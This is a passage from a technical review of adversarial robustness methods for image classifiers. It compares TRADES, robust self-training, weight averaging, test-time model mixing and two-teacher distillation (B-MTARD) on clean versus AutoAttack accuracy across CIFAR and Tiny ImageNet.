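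5. **The same student and schedule.** Give every method the same architecture, number of epochs, learning-rate schedule and data augmentation. *On Adversarial Robustness* points out that a much larger network can easily improve both accuracies. Zhao and colleagues ran two of their baselines, standard adversarial training and TRADES, with those methods' original settings, so some of MTARD's lead over them could come from the training recipe. Extra techniques such as weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights, should also go to every method or to none. *Robust Alignment* makes this point about its own rivals, and deals with it by adding its method to the code of one of the strongest of them.

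## Reaching a similar trade-off without a second teacher

With a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, B-MTARD reaches 88.20% clean and 47.44% AutoAttack accuracy. Its second teacher is justified only if simpler methods can't match those figures with the same network and data. These methods range from changing one number in the training loss to running two models at test time. Several use a normally trained model, as LBGAT does, but none trains a student under two fixed teachers.

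How much any method can gain depends on why robust training lowers clean accuracy. If the drop is unavoidable given the data, every method can only pick a point on a fixed trade-off curve.

### Whether the data force a trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents an artificial task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each point has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and one strong feature that equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each point also has $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

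Suppose $p=0.95$ and $d=3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. With $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, about 0.054, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so a normally trained classifier relies on that average. An attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta$, about 0.11, changes the mean of the weak features from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, and their average then has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The same attack can't flip the strong feature, which has size 1.

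A cleverer classifier doesn't escape, because attacked points look exactly like certain unaltered ones. An attacked point with label +1 and strong feature +1 has weak features that point to −1. So does an unaltered point with label −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. A classifier must give both the same answer, so getting the unaltered point right means getting the attacked one wrong. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

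$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% clean and robust accuracy. More training data does not remove this trade-off, because it comes from the distribution itself. The bound requires $p<1$ and an attacker who can shift every feature by at least $2\eta$.

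Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, doubted that real images are like this. They measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212 for training images and 0.220 for test images, about seven times the usual limit of 0.031. After they set aside a few duplicated or very noisy images, the smallest distance was also at least three times the limit on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet's classes.

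If every two classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is both accurate and robust. An attacker who moves an image by less than $r$ leaves it within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. Tsipras and colleagues' task doesn't meet this condition because its normal distributions overlap.

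The weak point is the step from a sample of images to the whole distribution. Points from Tsipras and colleagues' task would pass the same test, yet no classifier can be both accurate and robust on that task. Among 50,000 points with 3,072 weak features each, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, because there are so many noisy features. That is over 25 times the attack limit of 0.11. Distances between sampled images therefore show that an accurate and robust classifier exists for those images, but not that it's possible to learn one that works on new images. Yang and colleagues concede that their result doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy on the distribution, though they argue that near-identical images from different classes must at least be rare.

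Their second argument is stronger because it concerns networks that people train in practice. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 99.84% clean accuracy on training images and 83.51% on test images, and the gap between training and test accuracy under ten-step PGD was about 50 points. A network that fits its training set under attack has enough capacity, so the problem is generalisation. Adding dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, to TRADES with a weight of 6 raised clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69% and PGD accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

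### Robust self-training

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* how a shortage of data can produce the trade-off. They studied linear regression where a perfectly accurate and robust solution exists, and found that adding perturbed examples can raise clean error even when they are all labeled correctly.

To put numbers on their three-dimensional example, suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training point is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. Many weight vectors fit this point, and the standard estimator picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Now add a perturbed copy, (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 1. The smallest vector that fits both points is (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the variance of typical inputs is 1 along the first direction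 and 10 along the second, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

Robust self-training avoids this with extra unlabelled inputs. A standard model trained on the labelled data labels the extra inputs, and a new model then trains robustly on everything. In linear regression, this amounts to choosing the model whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to the standard model's, among those that fit the labelled data and are unaffected by the perturbations. In the example, this gives a vector of about (0.91, 0.09, 1), with an error of only 0.09.

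Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in this setting the clean error never exceeds the standard model's, and that the robust error equals the clean error. The true model is one of the candidates, which form a flat set, so moving from the standard model to the nearest candidate can't increase the distance to the true model. The proof assumes a linear model, noiseless targets, perturbations that never change the right answer and unlimited unlabelled data. An earlier paper from the same group, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), found that self-training mostly removed the trade-off in a small artificial regression problem.

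On CIFAR-10 they used a WideResNet-28-10, the 8/255 limit, a 20-step gradient attack and 500,000 unlabelled images from Tiny Images, a large web collection.

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| normal, with self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
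| robust self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The two robust self-training models beat the two ordinary robust models on both clean and robust accuracy. The promised result of no lost accuracy doesn't hold for deep networks, though. Normal self-training on the same images reaches 96.4% clean accuracy, so robust training still lowers it by at least 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 points without the extra images. Testing with AutoAttack would probably lower the robust accuracy figures by a few points.

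Most of the method's benefit seems to come from the extra unlabelled images. *Generalist* (Wang and Wang, 2023) tested a version that used only labelled data. With a ResNet-18, it reached 84.71% clean and 37.68% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 84.32% and 44.37% for adversarial training. Yang and colleagues found that without unlabelled data, the method was slightly more accurate and less robust than adversarial training.

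The standard model acts much like a clean teacher here, except that its labels for clean images also serve as targets for the perturbed versions. It takes little compute to train, and the final network is no larger. The main drawback is the size of the training set, since one pass over 550,000 images takes 11 times as many updates as one pass over CIFAR-10.

The two theories predict different things as data grow. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can help clean accuracy with few training images, especially on MNIST, but hurts it with many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the accuracy gap between normal and adversarial training shrinks as the training set grows. Both could be right over different ranges of training set size, and Raghunathan and colleagues cite simulations in which the gap first widens and then closes. The CIFAR-10 trend suggests that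 better training could still improve the trade-off on that dataset, but doesn't show by how much.

Raghunathan and colleagues argue that the trade-off can't be fundamental because humans are accurate and unaffected by tiny perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues answer that humans are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, robustness may rule out the last few points of clean accuracy.

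### Changing the TRADES weight

TRADES controls the trade-off with a weight $\lambda$ that balances two terms in its loss, one that reduces clean error and one that reduces boundary error. Clean error is the error on unaltered inputs, and boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly until the attack pushes them over a decision boundary. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into these two parts.

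Wang and Wang trained two networks on CIFAR-10 without extra data and tested them with AutoAttack. The half-and-half row is for ordinary cross-entropy training with equal weight on clean and adversarial images.

| Training | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 AutoAttack | WideResNet-32-10 clean | WideResNet-32-10 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 93.04% | 0% | 93.30% | 0% |
| adversarial training | 84.32% | 44.37% | 87.32% | 46.11% |
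| half and half | 87.84% | 40.06% | 89.27% | 44.81% |
| TRADES, $\lambda=6$ | 83.91% | 48.20% | 85.11% | 52.19% |
| TRADES, $\lambda=1$ | 87.88% | 40.32% | 87.20% | 49.81% |

On the ResNet-18, lowering the weight from 6 to 1 raises clean accuracy by 4 points and reduces robustness by 7.9 points, a loss of about two points for each point gained. On the larger network, the loss is nearly one point for each point gained. The loss per point also grows as clean accuracy rises. Wang and Wang trained a TRADES ResNet-18 to 89.91% clean accuracy, but its accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attack was only 30.20%. At $\lambda=1$, the ResNet-18 scored between 40% and 43% under the different versions of that attack.

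At about the same clean accuracy, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES is roughly seven points less robust than one trained with B-MTARD. This comparison covers only two TRADES weights, and intermediate values could do better than a straight line between them. Yang and colleagues tried three weights on CIFAR-10, and a weight of 3 beat a weight of 1 on both clean accuracy (85.55% against 84.96%) and ten-step PGD accuracy (46.63% against 43.66%). On CIFAR-100, the weight made little difference for Wang and Wang's ResNet-18, which reached 60.18% clean and 23.22% AutoAttack accuracy at $\lambda=1$ and 59.93% and 23.72% at $\lambda=6$.

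Changing the weight adds no computation at test time, but every new value needs another training run. Wang and Wang's TRADES run took 414 minutes on one RTX 3090 graphics card.

### Helper examples

Adversarial training may also lower clean accuracy by pushing decision boundaries further than robustness requires along the directions that attacks use. According to *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022), this excess margin moves the boundary into regions that belong to natural images of another class, and the effect grows with the perturbation limit used in training.

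Helper-based adversarial training (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) adds extra examples to each training batch and labels them with a normally trained model, to keep the decision boundary closer to where that model would put it. The normally trained model is in effect a clean teacher for the extra examples only. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) combines a related kind of helper example with existing remedies for robust overfitting. Those remedies tend to lower clean accuracy, but Hameed and Buesser report that the helper examples raised it again without compromising robustness.

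The method adds about 11% more computation per training step, counted the same way as for a clean teacher, and none at test time. This assumes that the helper examples reuse the perturbations the attack has already found, so each image needs one more forward and backward pass through the network and one forward pass through the standard model. *Robust Alignment* still cites the method in 2026, among other work on the trade-off.

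### Averaging the weights of two learners

Generalist trains two networks of the same architecture side by side. The clean learner sees only unaltered images and the robust learner only PGD examples, and each has its own learning rate and other settings. A third network, the global learner, never trains on images at all. It follows a running average of the other two networks' weights:

$$\theta_g\leftarrow0.999\,\theta_g+0.001\,\big[\gamma\theta_r+(1-\gamma)\theta_n\big]$$

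Here $\theta_r$ and $\theta_n$ are the weights of the robust and clean learners. From epoch 75 of 120, Wang and Wang restart both learners from the global weights every five epochs, which keeps the two networks from drifting too far apart to average. The best schedule held $\gamma$ at 1 until epoch 80, so that the global network followed only the robust learner, and then lowered $\gamma$ steadily to 0 to mix in the clean learner's weights.

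*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to other pairs of learners. One pair, a useful control, has no clean learner and instead combines a network trained against the usual L-infinity attack with one trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean size.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 AutoAttack | WideResNet-32-10 clean | WideResNet-32-10 AutoAttack |
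|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training | 84.32% | 44.37% | 87.32% | 46.11% |
| two robust learners | 86.94% | 46.24% | 88.10% | 53.29% |
| clean and robust learner | 89.09% | 46.07% | 91.03% | 52.91% |

Both pairs have higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training on both networks. The clean learner adds another 2 to 3 points of clean accuracy, but the pair without one is equally robust or slightly more so. The gain in robustness therefore probably comes from averaging and restarting.

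On the WideResNet, the clean and robust pair also beats TRADES on both clean and robust accuracy, at $\lambda=1$ and at $\lambda=6$. On the ResNet-18, it beats TRADES on both only at $\lambda=1$, because TRADES at $\lambda=6$ is 2.1 points more robust. The 2025 tables include TRADES only at $\lambda=1$, which makes the ResNet-18 comparison look more one-sided than it is.

How Generalist compares with B-MTARD depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, Generalist's ResNet-18 has 0.9 points more clean accuracy than B-MTARD's student and 1.4 points less robustness. A version with a lower learning rate for the clean learner reached 88.4% clean accuracy and 48.03% in a column that Wang and Wang label AutoAttack. That column seems to report a single component of AutoAttack, since its figure for the default settings, 46.37%, matches that component, while the full ensemble gave 46.07%. Subtracting the same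 0.3 points gives about 47.7% for the lower learning rate, which makes Generalist equal to B-MTARD or very slightly better on both measures. On CIFAR-100, Generalist's ResNet-18 reaches 62.97% clean and 23.96% AutoAttack accuracy, while B-MTARD's student has the same robustness and 2.1 points more clean accuracy.

Wang and Wang chose their checkpoints on the test set, so the figures are a little optimistic. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the gains over adversarial training are smaller. A ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 64.02% to 65.48%, and its AutoAttack accuracy rose from 34.96% to 35.88%.

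The papers also prove that, if the loss is convex in the weights, lowering each learner's error lowers a bound on the global network's error. Deep networks don't meet this condition, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

Generalist adds very little computation because normal training takes much less than PGD. A full run took 397 minutes on the ResNet-18, slightly less than TRADES, and the final network is the same size as any other ResNet-18. Generalist also needs no pretrained models, whereas two-teacher distillation requires finding or training a robust teacher first.

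### Mixing two models at test time

A clean and a robust model can also stay separate, with the system combining their outputs for every input. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the probabilities of a standard classifier $g$ and a robust classifier $h$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,g(x)+\alpha\,h(x),\qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le1$$

This is the same blend that gave a bad training label when two teachers shared an adversarial input, so it carries the same risk. In the worst case, an attack makes the standard model put all its probability on a wrong class. The mixture is still right if the robust model's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for every other class by at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. In the earlier three-class example, the robust model gave the correct class 55% and the next class 30%, a margin of 0.25, so $\alpha$ would have to be at least 0.8.

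Mixing works because robust models tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong on clean images. Bai and colleagues use this by replacing the standard model's output with 100% on its top class. The system then follows the standard model unless the robust model rates another class higher than that one by more than the threshold. The robust model's mistakes on clean images usually don't reach this threshold, so the system keeps the standard model's answer, but its correct answers under attack usually exceed it.

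MixedNUTS widens that difference by transforming the robust model's logits. It standardises them, pushes the small ones towards zero and raises the rest to a power. A grid search over 512 combinations picks the transformation's three parameters together with $\alpha$, maximising clean accuracy while keeping about 98.5% of the robust model's correct answers under attack. Neither network's weights change.

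The table compares MixedNUTS with its two component models and with adaptive smoothing, an earlier method from the same group that trains an extra network to set the mixture. GFLOPs are billions of arithmetic operations per image. Adaptive smoothing used an older robust model on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Model | Parameters | GFLOPs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | robust RaWideResNet-70-16 | 267M | 121 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
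| CIFAR-10 | standard ResNet-152 | 232M | 30 | 98.50% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | adaptive smoothing | 567M | 117 | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 500M | 151 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | robust WideResNet-70-16 | 267M | 78 | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | standard ResNet-152 | 233M | 30 | 91.38% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | adaptive smoothing | 567M | 117 | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 500M | 108 | 83.08% | 41.80% |
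| ImageNet | robust Swin-L | 198M | 68 | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet | standard ConvNeXt V2-L | 197M | 69 | 86.18% | 0% |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 395M | 137 | 81.48% | 58.50% |

The trade-off is much better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The method gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robustness on CIFAR-100, while on CIFAR-10 it gains 1.9 and loses 1.4. These differences matter more than the absolute figures from 2024, because the method takes any pair of models and a newer robust model could replace the old one.

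Bai and colleagues also found that mixing a TRADES model with a normally trained one gave a clearly better trade-off curve than training TRADES models at different weights. This comparison used WideResNet-34-10 models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Because the mixture is larger than a single model, they also trained a TRADES model of the same total size. The larger TRADES model did no better than the small one, though they suspect that the training schedule didn't suit it.

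In a mixture, reducing the standard model's output to its top class leaves no gradient for an attacker to follow, a textbook case of obfuscated gradients. Bai and colleagues therefore attacked a differentiable copy of the system that also exposed the robust model's raw logits. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack was 42.97% without access to those logits and 41.80% with it. The black-box Square Attack found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed without the logits, and none with them.

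Setting up the MixedNUTS mixture needs no training, only an attack on about 1,000 images, which took about an hour for CIFAR-100 and under three hours for ImageNet on one graphics card. An operator can change the balance later by rerunning the search, which takes seconds. But both models must process every input at test time, which adds 25% to the computation on CIFAR-10 and 39% on CIFAR-100, and doubles it on ImageNet. Two-teacher distillation instead does all the extra work in training and produces a single small network. Someone who needs a ResNet-18 on a phone can't use MixedNUTS, but it might be the easiest improvement available to someone who already serves a large robust model.

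### More data and larger networks

The largest gains on the leaderboards have come from data and scale. In 2021, a WideResNet-70-16 had 92.23% clean and 66.58% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 2023 RaWideResNet-70-16 in the table above has about the same number of parameters but needs 56% more computation per image. The leader in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, a WideResNet-94-16, has 93.6% clean and 75.28% AutoAttack accuracy, which is more than one point and almost nine points higher than the 2021 model.

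The CIFAR-100 results better separate the effect of training data from that of model size. A WideResNet-70-16 from 2020 had 69.15% clean and 36.88% AutoAttack accuracy. The 2023 model in the table has the same architecture and uses the same compute per image, and it reaches 75.22% and 42.67%. Bai and colleagues list the 2023 work among methods that train on synthetic images, which in this case come from diffusion models. The gain of about six points on each measure is larger than any of the two-teacher papers reports over its best rival, although the 2020 and 2023 training recipes differ in more than their data.

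Using a larger model can also improve the trade-off, up to a point. In Wang and Wang's experiments with TRADES at $\lambda=1$, moving from a ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-32-10, which has about four times as many parameters, raised AutoAttack accuracy by 9.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. Extra parameters don't always help, though, as Bai and colleagues found with their oversized TRADES model.

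Extra data lengthens training but doesn't enlarge the final network, and a larger network needs more computation for every input. The WideResNet-94-16 has over 30 times as many parameters as a ResNet-18. Extra images would also be easy to use in two-teacher training, since MTARD's loss needs no true labels. Someone with spare unlabelled images should probably use them before looking for a second teacher, and a fair test of the second teacher has to train every method on the same images.

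Even the leading robust models lose some clean accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 entry is almost five points less accurate on clean images than the standard ResNet-152 in Bai and colleagues' table, a model trained with additional data of its own. On CIFAR-100, the clean-accuracy gap between that table's robust and standard models is 16 points.

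## Testing whether the second teacher moves the frontier

In Zhao and colleagues' published results, B-MTARD students always have higher clean accuracy than students with one robust teacher, and usually lower robust accuracy. These results are equally consistent with the second teacher improving the frontier and with it moving the student along the same frontier. The comparisons below use AutoAttack where possible, because weaker attacks favour students with high clean accuracy.

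### Dominance in the published tables

Zhao and colleagues compare ten ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. Among these methods, SCORE is a modified version of TRADES. Fair-ARD and ABSLD are single-teacher distillation methods designed to make all classes similarly robust. Fair-ARD reweights the classes, and ABSLD changes how soft the teacher's labels are for each class.

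| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet clean | Tiny ImageNet AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 94.57% | 0% | 75.18% | 0% | 65.03% | 0% |
| adversarial training | 84.20% | 43.49% | 56.16% | 19.76% | 50.08% | 18.54% |
| TRADES | 83.00% | 49.03% | 57.75% | 23.26% | 48.45% | 16.66% |
| SCORE | 84.43% | 49.25% | 56.40% | 24.74% | 10.05% | 5.97% |
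| ARD | 84.11% | 48.20% | 60.11% | 25.71% | 53.22% | 19.91% |
| RSLAD | 83.99% | 50.98% | 58.25% | 26.50% | 48.78% | 17.11% |
| Fair-ARD | 83.41% | 49.21% | 57.81% | 26.22% | 46.64% | 17.51% |
| ABSLD | 83.21% | 50.60% | 56.77% | 25.38% | 47.21% | 17.84% |
| MTARD | 87.36% | 46.18% | 64.30% | 21.31% | 52.98% | 16.84% |
| B-MTARD | 88.20% | 47.44% | 65.08% | 23.98% | 56.81% | 17.71% |

On CIFAR-10, B-MTARD dominates only plain adversarial training and its own predecessor, MTARD. The other six robust networks all have higher AutoAttack accuracy. On CIFAR-100, B-MTARD also dominates TRADES, with robust accuracy 0.72 points higher, but it dominates none of the four single-teacher distillation methods.

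B-MTARD looks much better on Tiny ImageNet, where it dominates five of its eight robust rivals, but some of those wins are weak evidence. SCORE's 10.05% clean accuracy suggests that its training failed. The win over RSLAD depends on a surprising AutoAttack result. RSLAD is 0.6 points less robust than B-MTARD under AutoAttack, but 1.1 points more robust under PGD with a step of 2/255 and 1.2 points more robust under CW. B-MTARD's robust accuracy is only 0.20 points higher than Fair-ARD's, which is 20 images in a test set of 10,000. ARD, which uses one teacher, dominates MTARD on this dataset and is 2.2 points more robust than B-MTARD.

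With a MobileNetV2 student, B-MTARD dominates one rival on CIFAR-10, three on CIFAR-100 and four on Tiny ImageNet. Across both kinds of student and all three datasets, it dominates in three of 24 comparisons with single-teacher distillation methods, and all three are on Tiny ImageNet.

No competing method dominates B-MTARD in any of these comparisons either, but a network with very high clean accuracy is hard to dominate. Even the normal network, which has 0% robust accuracy, is undominated.

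Dominance also doesn't depend on the size of the margin. The ResNet-18 student in *CIARD* dominates B-MTARD's under PGD on CIFAR-10, but it classifies only two more attacked test images correctly.

### What a point of clean accuracy costs

When neither student is better on both clean and robust accuracy, we can compare them by the robust accuracy lost per point of clean accuracy gained. On CIFAR-10, B-MTARD gains 4.21 points of clean accuracy over RSLAD and loses 3.54 points of robust accuracy, or 0.84 robust points per clean point. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how much robust accuracy other methods lose for the same gain in clean accuracy.

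The simplest alternative, which needs no further training, is to choose at random for each input between the normal ResNet-18 and the RSLAD student. Matching B-MTARD's 88.20% clean accuracy requires choosing the normal network 39.8% of the time and the RSLAD student the other 60.2%. The normal network is always wrong under attack, so robust accuracy is 0.602 × 50.98%, or about 31%, compared with 47.44% for B-MTARD.

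The 31% is a lower bound. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the error of such a random choice is a convex function of the probabilities, so it never exceeds the weighted average of the networks' separate errors. The error can be lower than this average because the attacker has to commit to one perturbation before knowing which network will answer. If no single perturbation fools both networks, at least one of them still classifies the input correctly.

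For the random choice to match B-MTARD, this would have to happen on about 86% of the images where an attack can fool RSLAD. That is very unlikely with a network as fragile as the normal ResNet-18, and Dbouk and Shanbhag note that such images are hard to obtain in practice because perturbations tend to transfer between networks. Their bound also implies that mixing in a network with 0% robust accuracy cannot make this RSLAD student more robust.

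The table repeats the calculation for each student, against the most robust single-teacher method in each case.

| Student and dataset | Single-teacher rival | Clean points gained by B-MTARD | Robust points lost | Loss per point gained | Random choice, robust accuracy | B-MTARD, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RSLAD | 4.21 | 3.54 | 0.84 | 30.7% | 47.44% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | RSLAD | 6.83 | 2.52 | 0.37 | 15.8% | 23.98% |
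| PreActResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | ARD | 3.59 | 2.20 | 0.61 | 13.9% | 17.71% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | RSLAD | 5.89 | 5.65 | 0.96 | 21.1% | 44.58% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | RSLAD | 7.12 | 2.32 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 24.01% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | ABSLD | 4.90 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 12.0% | 15.68% |

B-MTARD beats the random choice in every comparison, by 4 to 23 points. It always loses less than one point of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gains. The loss per clean point gained looks smallest on CIFAR-100, partly because there is less robust accuracy to lose. As a share of RSLAD's robust accuracy, B-MTARD loses more on CIFAR-100 (9.5%) than on CIFAR-10 (6.9%).

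The second teacher makes a robust student much more accurate on clean inputs, with far less loss of robustness than the crudest mixture, which chooses between two models at random. But any reasonable way of retraining a network should beat that mixture, including ways that use one teacher.

### Why one setting per method can't settle it

Each row in the first table is one network trained with one choice of settings. TRADES has a weight $\lambda$, ARD has a weight on the hard labels, and RSLAD has $\alpha$, which divides the loss between clean and adversarial images. Adjusting any of these to favor clean accuracy would produce a more accurate but less robust network. A fair comparison needs the robust accuracy of RSLAD or ARD at 88% clean accuracy, which Zhao and colleagues' tables don't report.

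Other groups' experiments with single-teacher and no-teacher settings give mixed hints about whether the second teacher moves the frontier. In Wang and Wang's experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, lowering the TRADES weight from 6 to 1 lost about 2.0 robust points for each clean point gained. Goldblum and colleagues' MobileNetV2 student also lost about 2.0 per clean point, measured under PGD, when they gave hard labels a 5% weight. B-MTARD's losses of 0.84 and 0.96 per clean point look good by comparison.

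A third result points the other way. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* added a loss on clean images, using labels from the robust teacher alone. This raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 2.70 points and lowered its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.63, or 0.23 robust points lost per clean point gained.

The resulting student also compares well with the two-teacher one. Choosing randomly between the RSLAD and B-MTARD students, with the probabilities set to match its clean accuracy of 86.39%, would give a robust accuracy of about 49.0%. The single-teacher student is 0.8 points above that. The comparison isn't matched, because its teacher was much more robust than the robust teacher Zhao and colleagues used (63.38% against 53.08% under AutoAttack). Still, the result suggests that a better single-teacher method can fill much of the gap between RSLAD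 and B-MTARD.

*The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging* (Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou, 2025) reports a more complete test on a closely parallel problem in particle physics. It studies classifiers that identify which particle started a jet, the spray of debris from a high-energy collision. The classifiers should have a high AUC, which measures how well they separate two classes, and should be resilient, meaning that their AUC changes little when the test data come from a different simulation program. These two goals conflict, as clean and robust accuracy do.

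Gambhir and colleagues first scanned many architectures and sizes, for example ordinary networks with 2 to 10 hidden layers and up to 300 neurons in each, and drew the frontier through the best results. Then they distilled a complex network into simpler ones. They compared some of the students with mixtures of the teacher and an undistilled copy of the student, varying the mixture in steps of 10%, and those students beat the mixtures. But when they plotted all the students against the full scan, none passed the frontier, and students that started closer to it gained less.

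The published B-MTARD results correspond to the first half of that study. They show that the student beats a mixture of existing networks, but nobody has plotted the student against a full scan of the single-teacher methods.

### Mixing two kinds of teacher in AKD

AKD comes closer to a scan of the trade-off. Maroto and colleagues mixed normally trained and robust teachers to move a student smoothly between different balances of clean and robust accuracy, but a smooth curve doesn't by itself show that the frontier moved.

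The CIFAR-10 results are not encouraging. Choosing at random between the student of four normally trained teachers (86.91% clean accuracy, 45.64% under AutoAttack) and the student of four robust ones (82.96% and 47.96%), with the odds set to give 84.22% clean accuracy, would give about 47.2% robust accuracy. That is only 0.2 points above a ResNet-18 with the same clean accuracy that was trained without a teacher. None of the ResNet-18 students in the main CIFAR-10 comparisons, with either AKD or RSLAD, dominates that network.

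CIFAR-100 is different.

| Teacher for the ResNet-18 student | Teacher's weight $\alpha$ | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (adversarial training) | – | 56.91% | 19.67% |
| normally trained | 0.5 | 61.90% | 21.23% |
| normally trained | 0.6 | 62.09% | 19.56% |
| four normally trained | 0.5 | 63.11% | 21.98% |
| adversarially trained at 2/255 | 0.6 | 62.09% | 22.12% |
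| adversarially trained at 8/255 | 0.5 | 57.74% | 23.59% |
| adversarially trained at 8/255 | 0.75 | 56.87% | 24.61% |

The student of the 2/255 teacher gains 5.18 points of clean accuracy and 2.45 points of robust accuracy over adversarial training without a teacher, so it clearly dominates. A single normally trained teacher also produces a student that dominates at $\alpha=0.5$, but the robust gain disappears at $\alpha=0.6$. Maroto and colleagues suggest that teachers help more on CIFAR-100 because many of its classes are similar, and soft labels carry information about those similarities.

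This is the strongest published case of a clean or nearly clean teacher improving both accuracies at once, but it has two weaknesses as evidence for adding a second teacher. Each student in the table learned from one kind of teacher, so the experiment compares a clean teacher with no teacher and doesn't test adding a clean teacher to a robust one. The no-teacher baseline is also easy to beat. Wang and Wang's ResNet-18, trained without a teacher using TRADES at a weight of 1, reached 60.18% clean and 23.22% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100. The 2/255 student has 1.9 points higher clean accuracy than that network but 1.1 points lower AutoAttack accuracy. The training recipes differ, so a TRADES baseline inside the AKD experiment would have made the result much easier to interpret.

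### What the robust teacher contributes by itself

Papers on two-teacher training usually compare the full method with adversarial training that uses no teachers. The improvement attributed to the clean teacher therefore includes gains that the robust teacher would have produced alone.

The AKD experiments on a larger network show how big those gains can be. Maroto and colleagues adversarially trained a WideResNet-28 with extra generated images, weight averaging and heavier augmentation, then used it to teach a second network with the same architecture and recipe. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 87.78% for the teacher to 88.40% for the student, and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 58.18% to 61.23%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 61.98% to 62.18% and AutoAttack accuracy from 29.58% to 30.67%. The student improved on both measures without a clean teacher.

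Zhao and colleagues' results can be split in a similar way. In the table, the first step adds the robust teacher by moving from adversarial training to RSLAD (ARD on Tiny ImageNet), and the second adds the clean teacher by moving to B-MTARD.

| Dataset | Adding a robust teacher: clean | Adding a robust teacher: AutoAttack | Adding a clean teacher: clean | Adding a clean teacher: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
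| CIFAR-10 | −0.21 | +7.49 | +4.21 | −3.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | +2.09 | +6.74 | +6.83 | −2.52 |
| Tiny ImageNet | +3.14 | +1.37 | +3.59 | −2.20 |

Adding the robust teacher improves both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it raises robust accuracy by 7.5 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Adding the clean teacher raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy in every case. B-MTARD beats plain adversarial training on both measures on the CIFAR datasets because the robust teacher adds more robust accuracy than the clean teacher removes.

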